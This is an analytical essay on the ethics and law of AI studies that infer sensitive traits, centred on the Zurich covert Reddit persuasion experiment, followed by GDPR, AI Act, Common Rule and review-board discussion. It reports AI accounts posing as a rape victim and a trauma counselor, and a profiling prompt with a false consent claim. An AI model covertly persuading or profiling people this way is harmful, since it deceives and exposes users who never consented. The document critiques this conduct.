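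The draft paper *Can AI Change Your View?* describes software that skipped posts requiring recent knowledge and randomly assigned the rest to one of three conditions. Models then drafted 16 replies to each post, another model picked a winner through a knockout tournament, and an account posted the winner, typically after about 15 minutes. A researcher checked each comment before it was posted.

| Condition | What the model worked from | Comments that earned a delta (95% interval) |
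|---|---|---|
| Generic | The post | 17% (12–23%) |
| Personalization | The post and the author's inferred gender, age, ethnicity, location and politics | 18% (13–25%) |
| Community aligned | The post, with a model trained on comments that had earned deltas | 9% (5–14%) |
| Human commenters, for comparison | | 3% (2–3%) |

In the personalization condition, a model read the author's last 100 posts and comments and inferred the five traits. The prompt, reproduced in 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment*, listed possible clues such as regional slang, first jobs and the communities a user visited. It also included the false claim that the users had given informed consent and agreed to donate their data.

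The draft counts 1,061 posts, but its analysis covers only the 478 that were not later deleted. The people who wrote the deleted posts were still part of the experiment, because the accounts had already replied to them and, in one condition, a model had already profiled them.

Swissinfo's *How a fake news study tested ethical research boundaries* reports that a University of Zurich researcher submitted the plan to the Faculty of Arts and Social Sciences in April 2024 as one of four studies, and the only one with AI bots. The university told 404 Media that the ethics committee considered the study "exceptionally challenging". The committee advised the researchers to justify their approach better, inform participants as much as possible and comply fully with the platform's rules. The researchers then broke the community's ban on AI-generated comments and told nobody about the experiment until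 it was over.

The Zurich committee could only advise, whereas an American IRB could have refused approval. Swiss law requires a regional committee to approve research on diseases and on the structure and function of the human body. An experiment in changing opinions falls outside both categories, and the university describes its faculty committees' assessments of such work as "recommendations that are not legally binding". But the draft states that the university's ethics committee approved the study. The university also says that the lead researcher left in September 2024 and began the experiment only afterwards, so responsibility lies with the researchers.

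The team contacted the moderators on March 17, 2025, and the moderators told the community on April 26. According to the moderators' account in Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns*, the faculty's ethics commission investigated their complaint and gave the principal investigator a formal warning. It declined to stop publication, saying that it lacked the power to do so and that the risks were minimal compared with the value of the findings. The university later said that none of its researchers were engaged in the project while it ran, which is hard to reconcile with the warning unless the principal investigator and the departed researcher were different people.

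Within days of the disclosure, Reddit banned the accounts and announced legal demands, and the researchers decided not to publish. They later apologized. The findings are still easy to find because Retraction Watch kept a copy of the draft. The committee promised stricter review and said it would coordinate with online communities before experimental studies. Under that wording, a team that only copied and profiled people's posts might not have to consult those communities. Guidance from the University of Zurich (2025) tells applicants to name the committee in consent forms as a contact for complaints, but this does not help people who never receive a form.

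### Covert persuasion and inferred traits

Most of the criticism concerned deception. The accounts posed as a rape victim, a trauma counselor and a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter. Fiesler, who wrote the Twitter survey, called the study "one of the worst violations of research ethics I've ever seen" because it manipulated people without consent. Carissa Véliz, an ethicist at Oxford University, also objected to the "manipulation and deceit", according to The Week's *Secret AI experiment on Reddit accused of ethical violations*. These objections apply equally to the generic condition, in which no model profiled anyone.

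In Horizons' *The Reddit moderators rightfully think of themselves as protectors*, the bioethicist Samia Hurst of the University of Geneva gave a test for research without consent that is much like the American waiver conditions. The risk must be no greater than in daily life, there must be no other way to answer the question, and the knowledge must be valuable enough to justify going without consent. Participants must then be told what happened and be able to withdraw their data. Hurst thought the trauma-therapist persona probably failed the first requirement. She would also have required the moderators' permission, just as a researcher needs a school's permission to study its pupils.

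The objection to inferring traits applies only to the personalization condition, and it would hold even if the team had posted nothing. *How Far Did They Go?* (Jaidka and Ahmed, 2026) lists demographic profiling without informed consent among the complaints of users and moderators. Zurich's data protection commissioner, Dominika Blonski, was particularly concerned about the apparent profiling, though her office had not opened a formal investigation when she spoke to Swissinfo.

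One of the moderators told Retraction Watch that the researchers had failed to ask permission and had manipulated members "rather than simply observing data". The moderators also contrasted the experiment with a persuasion test by OpenAI that used a downloaded copy of the community's discussions. They might therefore have accepted a study that only guessed members' traits, especially if the researchers had asked first.

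It is unclear whether the committee ever considered the profiling. Alpert and Adams (2025) write in *We can't tell if we're being persuaded by a person* that it approved arguments based on values, and that the researchers never sought approval to switch to personalized ones. The claim seems to come from the moderators, since the technology site Notebookcheck attributes it to them. If they are right, the part of the study that inferred sensitive traits had no ethics review.

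The profiling also achieved little. If the 478 posts were divided about equally among the conditions, the personalized replies earned only about two more deltas than the generic ones, a gap that chance could easily produce. The draft does not report how often the inferred traits were correct, so the experiment provides almost no evidence about how well AI can infer them. Jaidka and Ahmed analysed 1,532 of the bots' comments and found references to an identity, such as a religion or an age group, in 46% of them, but the released archive does not show which comments drew on a profile. They considered their own analysis exempt from IRB review because the comments came from machines, although some were based on guesses about real people.

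Researchers could practicably have tested the inference with the study the false prompt described, in which informed volunteers donate their posting histories. Persuasion is harder to study with consent, because people who know a reply is an AI experiment may resist it. Yet *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (2026) reports a covert experiment whose participants consented at the start, after researchers told them they might encounter persuasive information.

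## European data protection rules on inferred traits

A researcher in the European Union who runs a study like the Pittsburgh one must comply with the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) as well as satisfy an ethics board. Since 2018, the GDPR has applied to almost anyone who handles personal data, including companies and students, with or without a government grant. It covers researchers based in the EU wherever the people they study live, so it would protect the Pittsburgh users if the researcher worked at a university in Lyon. Even if an ethics board waives consent, the study still needs a separate legal basis under the GDPR.

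Normally nobody approves the plan under the GDPR before work starts. The university decides whether it complies and must be able to justify its decision. The national data protection authority may investigate later, often after a complaint, but people who don't know that a model has profiled them are unlikely to complain.

### The steps for a researcher

1. Are the data personal?
2. Does the researcher have a legal basis under Article 6?
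3. Do the data fall into one of the special categories in Article 9?
4. If so, which exception in Article 9 applies?
5. Which safeguards does Article 89 then require?

Under the GDPR, personal data means any information relating to an identified or identifiable person, and identifiers include online ones such as usernames. Whether someone is identifiable depends on the means that the researcher or anyone else is reasonably likely to use to identify them, whereas the Common Rule test is limited to what the investigator can readily find out. When software can identify some pseudonymous writers for a few dollars each, a file of usernames and comments will usually count as personal data.

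Comments may still be personal data after the usernames are deleted. In September 2025 the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) ruled that data under code names can be personal for one holder and not for another, depending on whether each has the means to identify people. A company running a language model might argue that comments without names are not personal data in its hands, but this argument is weaker if its model can identify the writer.

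The main guidance on the legal basis is *Guidelines 1/2026 on processing of personal data for scientific research purposes* (2026), a consultation draft from the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the national authorities. A public university can usually rely on its task of doing research in the public interest, if a law gives it that task. A company or private institute can ask for consent or claim a legitimate interest, which it must weigh against the interests of the people studied. The EDPB gives research considerable weight in that balance, but the researcher must also consider what people reasonably expect and what risks remain after safeguards.

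### When a guess becomes special-category data

Unless an exception applies, Article 9 prohibits using data that reveals ethnic origin, political opinions, religious beliefs or trade union membership, or data about health, sex life or sexual orientation. It also covers genetic data and biometric data used to identify someone. Of the model's three guesses about the Pittsburgh user, only diabetes falls under Article 9.

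In case C-184/20, decided in August 2022, the CJEU considered personal data from which a reader could infer a sensitive trait. Lithuania required the heads of publicly funded organizations to declare their private interests, including the name of a spouse or partner, and published declarations online. No declaration stated anyone's sexual orientation, but the partner's name often revealed it. The court therefore held that the names were special-category data, according to law.co.il's *EU Court Takes a Broad View of the Term “Special Categories of Data”* (2022). The law firm Pinsent Masons notes that the ruling barred Lithuania from publishing such names online.

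The CJEU went further in *Lindenapotheke* (2024), in which a competitor sued a German pharmacist over the handling of customers' data from sales of non-prescription medicines on Amazon. The court held that a customer's name, address and order were health data because anyone could link the person to the medicine and its uses. Data qualified if they could reveal someone's health through "an intellectual operation involving collation or deduction". A certain degree of probability sufficed, even though the customer might be buying for somebody else. The prohibition on processing such data applied whether or not the conclusion was correct or the seller wanted to draw it.

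In *Case C-474/24* (July 2026), the CJEU limited what counts as health data. Four athletes had objected to an Austrian practice of publishing the names of people banned for doping. The court held that a doping ban is not, in principle, health data. The name of the banned substance generally isn't either, though it may become health data when combined with other information, such as that the athlete took it for a specific illness.

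In the forum study, the remark about the arm sensor, like the name of the banned substance, is probably not health data on its own, since some healthy people wear sensors too. It may become health data when combined with other remarks, such as one about low blood sugar at night, even before a model processes it. Once the model writes "diabetes" beside the username, there is little doubt that this is health data, because the EDPB's guidelines expressly include sensitive information that researchers infer.

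If an AI wrongly infers that a healthy user is ill, the researcher still holds special-category data about that user. The US rules leave unclear whether a false inference is information about someone, but the CJEU bases its answer on the purpose of protecting people from risk. The three judgments concerned publication and sales rather than research or AI, so applying them here relies on their reasoning and on the EDPB's draft.

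### The exception for data people have made public

Article 9 permits the use of data that a person has "manifestly made public". The EDPB interprets this narrowly, requiring that the person intended, by a clear affirmative action, to make the data accessible to the general public. Researchers using social media data should check whether posts are public by default or only after the user changes a setting, and should leave out facts that a friend or relative posted.

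The European Data Protection Board (EDPB) describes a psychology institute that studies young adults' health using their public profiles. The institute confirms that users chose to make the profiles public, replaces their names with codes, tells them about the study through the platform and lets them object. On those facts the EDPB considers the study lawful.

The Pittsburgh researcher could not apply that reasoning directly, because the user had made the sensor public but not the diabetes. In 2024 the CJEU ruled that Meta was not entitled to use other data about the sexual orientation of Max Schrems, an Austrian privacy campaigner, just because he had spoken about it at a public event. The EDPB concludes more generally that publishing one piece of sensitive information does not make other information in the same category public. By that reasoning, a remark about a swimming accessory would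 hardly make a diagnosis public. A user who wrote "I'm diabetic" in an open forum would be in a different position, but only regarding diabetes.

### The research exception and its safeguards

A researcher who cannot rely on the public-data exception or obtain explicit consent can use the exception for scientific research, but only if a separate national or European law permits the processing and protects the people concerned. Germany's data protection act, one of the laws the EDPB lists, allows such research without consent if the researcher's interests substantially outweigh those of the people studied. Sweden combines the ethics and data protection checks by making ethics approval a legal condition for research on sensitive personal data.

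The project must also qualify as scientific research. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB) lists six factors: a methodical approach, adherence to the field's ethical standards, verifiable and shared results, independent and qualified researchers, the aim of adding to society's knowledge, and the potential to contribute something new. A project that meets all six can be presumed to be research, and others need a specific justification. A company's capability demonstration could qualify, since the EDPB accepts commercial research, but one that skips ethics review and publishes no verifiable results would have trouble doing so.

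Article 89 of the GDPR requires researchers to work without identifying people whenever the purpose allows. The EDPB prefers anonymous data, then coded data, and accepts directly identifying data only where strictly necessary. This gives researchers a legal as well as an ethical reason to use invented profiles where these would answer the research question.

The EDPB also expects researchers to assess risks beyond privacy, including discrimination and stigma. Large-scale use of special-category data requires a formal impact assessment. Under the draft, the duty to inform people also covers data that a researcher generates about them, unless informing them is impossible, would take disproportionate effort or would seriously impair the research. A University of Lyon team probably could not write to each of a thousand pseudonymous users, but it might post a notice in the forum.

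### The AI Act's ban on sorting people by their bodies

The EU's Artificial Intelligence Act adds a narrower rule. Since February 2025, Article 5 has banned selling or using AI systems that sort individuals by their biometric data to infer race, political opinions, trade union membership, religious or philosophical beliefs, sex life or sexual orientation. The ban does not cover the Pittsburgh study, because health is not on the list and forum comments are not biometric data in any ordinary sense.

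Software that guesses sexual orientation from faces is a fairly clear case of what the ban covers. But in later tests of the 2017 face study, software could predict orientation from a strip of background around a masked face. A system that relied only on the background would arguably use no biometric data and so fall outside the ban, while exposing the same people.

Article 2 of the AI Act excludes AI systems developed and put into service solely for scientific research. This would cover a classifier that a university builds for one study and never releases. According to recital 25, part of the Act's explanatory introduction, other AI systems used in research remain subject to the Act. A team that uploaded dating-profile photographs to a commercial model and asked for each person's sexual orientation would therefore have a weaker claim to the exclusion than a team that trained its own classifier.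 The exclusion applies only to the AI Act, so the GDPR still applies to both teams.

The 2017 study was done at an American university, using American profiles, before either law applied. The table compares how the two laws would probably apply today to a European repeat of that study and to the forum study.

| Question | Illness guessed from forum comments | Orientation guessed from dating photos |
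|---|---|---|
| Personal data? | Yes, if someone could reasonably trace the account | Yes, because a face can identify a person |
| Special-category data? | Yes, once the comments or the guess point to an illness | Yes, both the daters' stated preferences and the guesses |
| Made public by the person? | Not the inferred illness | Perhaps the stated preference, if the dater chose to show it to everyone |
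| Research exception? | Only through a national or EU law | Only through a national or EU law |
| AI Act ban? | Outside | Inside, unless the research exclusion applies |
| AI Act research exclusion? | Not needed | Yes for a classifier built only for the study, doubtful for a commercial model |

### Proposed changes to the GDPR

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package meant to simplify EU digital law. It would have narrowed the definition of personal data, partly in response to the court's September 2025 ruling, according to IAPP's *EU member states' leaked Digital Omnibus compromise proposal eliminates revised GDPR definition* (2026). European data protection authorities objected. On October 21, 2026, the member states agreed on their negotiating position in the Council of the EU. They kept the existing definition and added wording on coded data, as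 White reported in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*.

The Commission also proposed the GDPR's first definition of scientific research. It covers technological development and demonstration, requires adherence to ethical standards and allows a commercial aim. An early Council draft dropped the definition, according to *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) by EDRi, a network of digital rights groups. The Council's final position seems to include a definition again, because Science Europe, an association of research funders and institutions, welcomes the position's progress on the subject in its *Position Statement on the Digital Omnibus* (November 27), while asking for further changes.

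Members of the European Parliament disagree about which AI work counts as scientific research. *What Counts as Scientific Research?* (Wyber, 2026) describes amendments that would confirm that testing and validating AI systems can be research, and others that would exclude developing, training or optimizing AI. Depending on its wording, an exclusion might deny the research exception to studies that test what a model can infer. At the end of November, Parliament and the Council still had to negotiate a final text, so the current GDPR remains in force. The EDPB could also change its guidance, which it adopted in April for a consultation that ran until June 25.

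### Whether the law can still sort sensitive data from ordinary data

In *The AI Inference Problem in Privacy Law* (October 2026), the legal scholar Daniel Solove argues that inference undermines this whole structure. He cites the American retailer Target, which worked out from purchases such as unscented lotion and cotton balls that customers were pregnant. People who agree to share their purchases have not agreed to reveal a pregnancy, so notices and consent give them little control. And if ordinary data easily reveal sensitive facts, deciding which data deserve special protection becomes "nearly impossible". To protect people from such inferences, the law may have to treat almost all data as sensitive.

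Some lawyers criticize the CJEU's approach. Mondaq's *May you inadvertently be processing special category data* asks whether a shop selling halal food now holds data on its customers' religion. Bird & Bird's *Feeling unwell after the CJEU's Lindenapotheke decision* doubts that explicit consent for an online medicine order would protect anyone, since it may become one more box to tick. Solove's *Data Is What Data Does* (2023) had already proposed regulating use, harm and risk instead of categories of data.

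One reply is that a law can regulate the inference when someone makes it, without classifying all the underlying data beforehand. Colorado does this for "sensitive data inferences", such as deducing a person's religion from a visit to a mosque. Companies must delete these within hours unless an exception applies, according to IAPP's *Privacy by proxy*. The British regulator's guidance considers whether the organization intends to infer something sensitive, which would exclude most grocers. The CJEU's doping judgment also shows that a court can set limits under the broad approach, although it left the final decision on the athletes' data to the Austrian court.

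Solove's criticism of consent applies less to research than to commerce. He writes that the GDPR "requires opt-in", but consent is only one of several legal bases, and European researchers often use others. The data in a study of what AI can infer are also easier to classify than a supermarket's records, because the researchers choose which trait to infer before they start. If the model's task is to guess illnesses, they know they are handling health data.

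Publishing research that infers sensitive traits strengthens Solove's argument. The CJEU asks whether data are capable of revealing a sensitive trait, and the court has not said how probable the conclusion must be. Once a study shows that the brightness of a dating photograph carries some information about sexual orientation, anyone who holds such photographs will find it harder to argue that they are ordinary data.

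## Risks to people outside the study

A published method for inferring traits can harm people whose data the researcher never held. The study's data can also harm people who appear in it only because someone else wrote about them. American ethics boards have little authority over either risk, partly because of one sentence in the Common Rule.

### Four kinds of third party

A third party is someone who is not a subject of a study but whom its data, tool or findings may harm. A study like the Pittsburgh one could affect four kinds:

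- People mentioned in a subject's data. The forum user might write that a named colleague on the ward is just back from rehab.
- Relatives and friends about whom something follows. If the model infers that a user has Huntington's disease, an inherited brain disorder, each of the user's children has a one-in-two chance of carrying the gene, even if no comment mentions them.
- Members of the group described. The Stanford study's claims about the jaws and noses of gay men applied to every gay man, including those who had never used a dating site.
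- People on whom others later use the method. An employer could copy the prompt from the paper and run it on job applicants' old comments.

The researcher can control some of these harms more than others. The colleague and the children are in danger mainly if the researcher's file leaks, so deleting it removes most of the risk. Group members face stigma once the paper is published, which careful wording can reduce. Job applicants are in danger for as long as anyone uses the method, and the researcher can affect this only by deciding how much to publish.

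Medical researchers have known about risks to third parties for longer than AI researchers have. *The Protection of Non-Subjects from Research Harm* (2022), by SACHRP, the committee that advised HHS on research ethics, collects 15 examples, most involving viruses, radiation or genes. The example closest to a capability demonstration tested whether credit scores predict academic and professional success. The committee thought the findings could stigmatize poorer people and worsen discrimination against low-income doctors applying for hospital training posts, whether or not they had been in the study.

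### The long-range effects clause

An IRB can approve a study only if it finds, under section 46.111(a)(2) of the Code of Federal Regulations, that the risks to subjects are reasonable in relation to the expected benefits to them and the importance of the knowledge the study may produce. Under the same paragraph, the board "should not consider possible long-range effects of applying knowledge gained in the research", such as effects on public policy, to be among the risks for which it is responsible.

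HHS put the sentence into its regulations in January 1981, two years after the Belmont Report. Social scientists, led by the political scientist Ithiel de Sola Pool, were then protesting that review boards would censor their work. The regulation does not explain the clause, but its example of public policy suggests that a board reviewing a study of welfare payments should consider whether the study is safe for the families in it, and should not reject it because a legislature might read the results and cut welfare.

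Under the clause, a board may count the importance of the knowledge as a benefit but should leave out the harm that people may do with it. Elisa Hurley, then head of a professional association for research ethics, pointed this out in PRIM&R's *AI and the “downstream” risks of research*, using the 2017 sexual-orientation study as one example. In the forum study, the board could count the value of warning millions of users, but not the danger that a stalker would use the method on one of them.

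SACHRP found the same imbalance in the rules on consent. Researchers must tell subjects about expected benefits "to the subject or to others", but the only risks they must describe are those to the subject.

The clause affects the four kinds of third party differently.

| Third party | Main source of harm | What the Common Rule lets a board do |
|---|---|---|
| People mentioned in the data | A leaked or published file | The clause does not apply, and the person may even count as a subject |
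| Relatives and friends | A leaked or published file | The clause does not apply, but the approval criteria refer only to risks to subjects |
| Members of the group described | The published findings | Disputed; many boards think the clause excludes this harm |
| People on whom others use the method | Later use by strangers | The clause excludes this harm on nearly any reading |

If someone posts on an open forum that a colleague is in rehab, the colleague may count as a research subject, because a researcher who collects the post obtains information about an identifiable living person. This depends on whether the fact is still private once it has been posted.

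### What a board may still consider

The Common Rule's approval criteria do not mention risks to a user's children, but nothing in the rule forbids a board from considering them. The rule also requires boards to have procedures for reporting unanticipated problems involving risks to subjects "or others". The Secretary's Advisory Committee on Human Research Protections concluded that boards should identify and reduce risks to people outside a study, and said many already did.

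To separate these risks from the ones the clause excludes, the committee proposed a test of "causal proximity", meaning how directly and immediately a harm follows from the research. Its example was a study of aggression in the younger brothers of teenagers with criminal records. Such a study could stigmatize the families of any teenager with a record. The committee considered this a direct effect, which a board could reduce through the study's design and the way researchers report it. The results might also lead officials to put such families under surveillance, but the committee considered that too speculative for a board to consider.

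SACHRP also said that a board should consider risks to outsiders only when they exceed the risks of daily life, and should weigh how likely, serious and foreseeable they are. The board may ask researchers to inform the people concerned, or decide that informing them would do more harm, for instance if telling the colleague about the comment would start a quarrel on the ward.

For a capability demonstration, the test clearly covers the answer file, because harm follows directly if the researcher publishes comments that name the colleague. Misuse of the method is harder to classify because a stalker has to choose to use a prompt, whereas a virus spreads from a volunteer to a partner without anyone choosing to spread it. The committee treated an insurer's refusal to cover a bereaved family as remote from the research that identified the family, which suggests it would treat the stalker's act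 the same way. But when the method is a paragraph that anyone can paste into a chatbot, the decision to use it is the only step between publication and harm.

Boards also disagree about how binding the clause is. Doerr and Meeder (2022), in *Big Health Data Research and Group Harm*, report from their own experience and conversations with colleagues that some research-ethics professionals treat it as an absolute ban. Others think "should not" is weaker than "cannot", so they allow limited discussion of group harm. Doerr and Meeder did not count how many people hold each view. Some institutions have set up boards that are free to consider long-range effects. In later advice on AI, SACHRP expected most boards to read the clause as excluding group harms caused by profiling.

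### How many people a tool would wrongly flag

Reviewers who wanted to consider later use would need to know how many people a tool exposes and how many it mislabels. Both numbers depend on how common the trait is, as well as on the accuracy reported in the paper.

Suppose an employer or a police force runs a tool on 10,000 people, of whom 500 have the trait. The tool flags 80% of the people who have the trait (its sensitivity) and correctly leaves 80% of the others unflagged (its specificity).

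| | Has the trait (500) | Does not have the trait (9,500) |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged (2,300) | 400 people exposed, who may lose a job, be arrested or face violence | 1,900 people mislabelled, who may suffer the same things and cannot easily prove the tool wrong |
| Not flagged (7,700) | 100 people missed, who are safer from exposure but lose out if the tool decides who gets help | 7,600 people correctly passed over, though someone has still searched their data for the trait |

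The share of flagged people who have the trait is

400 / (400 + 1,900) ≈ 17%

More generally, if p is the share of people with the trait, s the sensitivity and t the specificity, the share is

ps / (ps + (1 − p)(1 − t))

The tool is right about 8,000 of the 10,000 people, so its makers could truthfully report 80% accuracy. But a tool that flagged nobody would be right about 9,500. If half the people had the trait, as in the Stanford sample, 80% of the flags would be right. A researcher who tests a tool on a balanced sample can therefore lead readers to greatly overestimate how often a flag would be right in an ordinary population.

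The tool can be dangerous even though it is inaccurate. Suppose the police in a country that punishes gay sex use it on 10,000 people, 500 of whom are gay, and question everyone it flags. They question 2,300 people instead of 10,000 and still reach 400 of the 500 gay people. This saves a great deal of work for police who don't mind that most of the people they question are straight. The tool's inaccuracy also harms the 1,900 straight people it wrongly flags.

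If an employer quietly rejects everyone a model flags as having a sensitive trait, most of the people harmed will not have the trait. They are unlikely to find out why they were rejected, and it would be hard for them to prove that they are not gay or not planning to have a child.

A tool that gives a confidence score, and no answer when the score is low, might, for example, flag 150 of the 500 people who have the trait and 38 of the 9,500 who do not.

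| | Flags with 80% sensitivity and specificity | Flags only when confident |
|---|---|---|
| People with the trait flagged | 400 | 150 |
| People without the trait flagged | 1,900 | 38 |
| Share of flags that are right | 17% | 80% |

The number of people flagged drops from 2,300 to 188, so far fewer are mislabelled and fewer are exposed. But each flag is more dangerous to the person flagged. An employer who would ignore a 17% chance that a flag is correct may act on an 80% chance, and the 38 people wrongly flagged will have more trouble being believed. The shorter list is still enough for a blackmailer, who needs only a few people worth approaching.

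The language-model studies of 2026 suggest that this case is more realistic, since the models' stated confidence helped separate good guesses from bad ones. The low share of correct flags in the first calculation is therefore little reassurance about such tools.

A tool's confidence figures also depend on the population. A flag multiplies the odds that a person has the trait by s / (1 − t), which is 4 for the first tool. Among the 10,000 people, the odds start at 500 to 9,500, or 1 to 19, and a flag raises them to 4 to 19, a 17% chance. In a balanced sample, the odds start at 1 to 1 and a flag raises them to 4 to 1, an 80% chance. A tool calibrated on the balanced sample would therefore report 80% for someone whose real chance is 17%. A reviewer should ask what share of the test sample had the trait and whether the paper gives results for a realistic share.

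All 10,000 people in this example are outside the study, so under the long-range effects clause a US board would not consider them when deciding whether to approve the research.

### The case for letting boards consider these harms

Doerr and Meeder think the clause conflicts with the Belmont Report, the basis for the Common Rule. The report notes that research can also affect subjects' families and special groups in society. It gives special weight to effects on the subjects themselves, but it does not tell reviewers to ignore everyone else.

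This reasoning about health data also applies to studies that demonstrate what AI can infer. Researchers usually protect people by removing names, but the features that groups share remain in the data, so the analysis produces knowledge about groups even when no individual is identifiable. People may be assigned to a group that they do not think they belong to or do not want to be publicly linked with.

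The main example is a 2019 study of an American system for choosing patients who need extra care. The system used the past cost of patients' care to estimate their need. Black patients had less access to care, so their care cost less, and the system underestimated how ill they were. Correcting this would have raised the Black share of patients receiving extra help from 17.7% to 46.5%. The harm reached patients when hospitals used the system, so a board that considered only the people in the original dataset would have missed it. Some harms of this kind can be measured, although researchers measured this one after the system was in use.

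Duties to people outside a study have precedents. From 1975 the US government compensated 22 wives, 17 children and two grandchildren who had probably caught syphilis through men in the Tuskegee study. In 2017 a panel chaired by the bioethicist Seema Shah advised against deliberately infecting volunteers with the Zika virus for the time being, partly because volunteers might infect their sexual partners and, through them, a fetus. Both cases involve harm that spreads physically from a subject, so they are weaker precedents for harm that depends on what strangers do with a finding.

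A dispute over genetic research is closer to the case of inferred traits. Members of the Havasupai Tribe in Arizona gave blood for diabetes research, and researchers at Arizona State University also used it to study schizophrenia and the tribe's origins. Tribe members objected to what the research implied about them as a people. SACHRP cited the case as evidence that groups may judge the value of research differently from the scientists. Because US law recognizes tribes as sovereign, they can adapt the research rules for their own communities, but gay people and people with diabetes have no comparable power.

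### The case against

Waeiss, Levi and colleagues (2025), in *Looking Beyond the IRB*, share the concern about group harm but oppose making IRBs responsible for addressing it. They describe the boards as overburdened and short of resources, and say that members often lack training and may not know the existing rules well. They also see no strong evidence that complying with IRBs protects participants. If boards struggle with risks to participants, they are unlikely to predict well how employers or governments will use a piece of software.

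SACHRP was more optimistic about boards' expertise, and pointed out that they can get help from others. Universities already have specialist committees for radiation and genetically modified organisms, and a board can rely on their judgment. This helps less with capability demonstrations, because most universities have no committee for software that reveals private information about people, although a few have set up reviews that could cover it.

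Informed consent cannot solve the problem either. Waeiss and colleagues point out that a person who declines to take part because a study might harm their group is still exposed to that harm if other members agree. A gay man who kept his photograph out of the Stanford dataset would not have been protected if the classifier still worked on him.

Consulting the group instead requires identifying who belongs to it. Gay people have advocacy organizations that a researcher can contact, as the Stanford team did. But a model may find that people with a certain writing habit tend to be in debt, and no organization represents them. Requiring consultation also creates unpaid work for communities that researchers often study.

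Concern about censorship is a reason to keep some version of the clause. Almost any finding could help someone do harm, so a board free to consider every later use could find a reason to reject almost any study. One university's board might object to research on immigrants and another's to research on gun owners, both citing group harm. Capability demonstrations would be especially vulnerable because their purpose is to show a possible harm. A board might block a study showing that the police could infer religion from shopping records, and the people at risk would not learn of the danger.

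Delay also has a drawback, because people who already know a method can go on using it while a board considers how someone might misuse it. Waeiss and colleagues add that a larger role for boards may encourage researchers to treat ethics as someone else's responsibility, even though researchers are the only people involved at every stage.

These objections apply much more strongly to a duty to predict all later effects than to permission to ask limited questions. A board can ask, without making a political judgment, whether the data name people who never joined the forum, or whether the paper needs to include a working prompt. The second question concerns later use, so a cautious board may think the clause forbids it. Replacing "should not consider" with "may consider direct and foreseeable" effects would remove that obstacle without requiring boards to predict public policy. It would not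 help with studies that never reach a board, including many that use public posts.

### Canada's broader definition of risk

Institutions must follow the *Tri-Council Policy Statement*, a joint ethics policy, to receive money from Canada's three federal research funders. The 2018 edition, as quoted by SACHRP, states that "risk may involve harm to participants or others". The policy notes that research in fields such as epidemiology, genetics and sociology may present risks to communities, societies or other defined groups. A separate chapter on research with First Nations, Inuit and Métis communities calls for researchers to engage with those their work is likely to affect.

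A Canadian board reviewing the Stanford study could therefore have asked how it might affect gay people outside the dataset. An American board would first have had to decide whether the clause allowed that question. Canada's policy does not list inferred traits or misuse of software, so a Canadian board would still have to judge whether the general wording covers them.

The Canadian policy also has an exemption much like the American one. Boards do not need to review research that relies only on information in the public domain when the people concerned have no reasonable expectation of privacy. The forum study might qualify. Another exemption covers research that reuses anonymous information, but only if linking the data does not produce identifiable information. That condition excludes successful re-identification more clearly than the Common Rule does.

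Waeiss and colleagues write that only US boards are prohibited from considering later consequences. But allowing boards to consider them does not seem to change much. The Ada Lovelace Institute found that university boards in Britain, which has no such prohibition, still usually do not assess the effects of research on society. In Australia, *Empowering human research ethics committees to review genomics applications* quotes one participant with expertise in genomics who thought that researchers should include a plan for group harms in their ethics application. This is one person's view of good practice, but boards could ask for such a plan.

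### What SACHRP recommended and what followed

OHRP held a workshop in September 2021 on whether IRBs should have any role in reviewing third-party risk. SACHRP's paper on people outside the study followed in March 2022. In July, the committee approved a first version of its advice on AI, noting that members had not agreed on a background description of the technology. It approved the final version, *IRB Considerations on the Use of Artificial Intelligence in Human Subjects Research* (2022), on October 19.

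The committee recommended that the health secretary consider setting up forums where people could discuss how to protect the interests of groups that AI research predictably affects. It also recommended formal guidance so that HHS would weigh the benefits and harms to these groups when deciding which AI projects to fund.

The committee did not ask HHS to delete the long-range effects clause. Its recommendation would have had funders consider a project's effects on society, which the clause does not prevent them from doing. The committee also doubted that universities could handle the problem separately, because many of the harms spread far beyond any one institution and separate approaches would protect some people better than others.

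HHS does not appear to have set up the forums or issued the guidance. In April 2026 the Congressional Research Service still listed as an open question whether the Common Rule adequately protects people whose identifiable data researchers use to develop AI. The planned revision of the rule, as Gill describes it, concerns the burden on researchers and the meaning of "undue influence" over subjects, and does not mention third parties.

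HHS ended SACHRP in 2025, but the committee's advice remains online, and at least one board has used it. Teachers College, Columbia University, built its guidance for researchers around the committee's ten questions. One asks what ethical considerations apply to people who are not human subjects, but the college's answer offers no advice about those people.

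## Reviews that consider effects on society

The long-range effects clause restricts only ethics boards working under the Common Rule. Funders, conferences and journals can ask how a study may affect people who did not take part in it, and some do. Most have leverage only because researchers want funding from them before the work starts or publication after it ends.

### Stanford's Ethics and Society Review

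In 2020 Stanford University, whose IRB had approved the 2017 face study, began a separate review of how AI research may affect society. The Ethics and Society Review (ESR) covers grants from the university's Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI), which releases the money only after researchers complete the review. Bernstein, Rajala and colleagues (2021), who run the scheme, say they tied it to funding because most AI research at Stanford never goes before the IRB, but researchers often seek funding.

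Applicants add a short statement to their proposal describing the risks to the society the project concerns, to groups within that society and to the rest of the world. They then propose principles that anyone in their field should follow to reduce those risks, and show how their own design applies them. The organizers began requiring these principles after early applicants named risks only to argue that they were unlikely. The instructions also tell applicants to imagine that "a company outside of your control decides to replicate it", so the Pittsburgh researcher would have to consider an insurer running the same prompt.

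HAI judges scientific merit first and sends the panel the proposals it hopes to fund. Two professors, one who knows the field and one with a different perspective, read each proposal and rate their concern from 1 to 5. The panel, whose members have come from departments including anthropology, computer science, medicine and philosophy, then discusses the most worrying proposals. It can support a proposal, send it back with questions or, as a last resort, recommend against it. HAI makes the final decision.

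In its first year the panel reviewed 41 proposals. It sent back all six large proposals and 10 of the 35 small "seed" proposals, and eventually supported all 41. For 26 of the seed proposals, panel members raised at least one risk that the applicants had not mentioned. Misuse by hostile people or governments came up in 10 applicants' statements and eight panel responses. The use of public data without people's knowledge, which is central to the forum study, came up in two of the responses and none of the statements.

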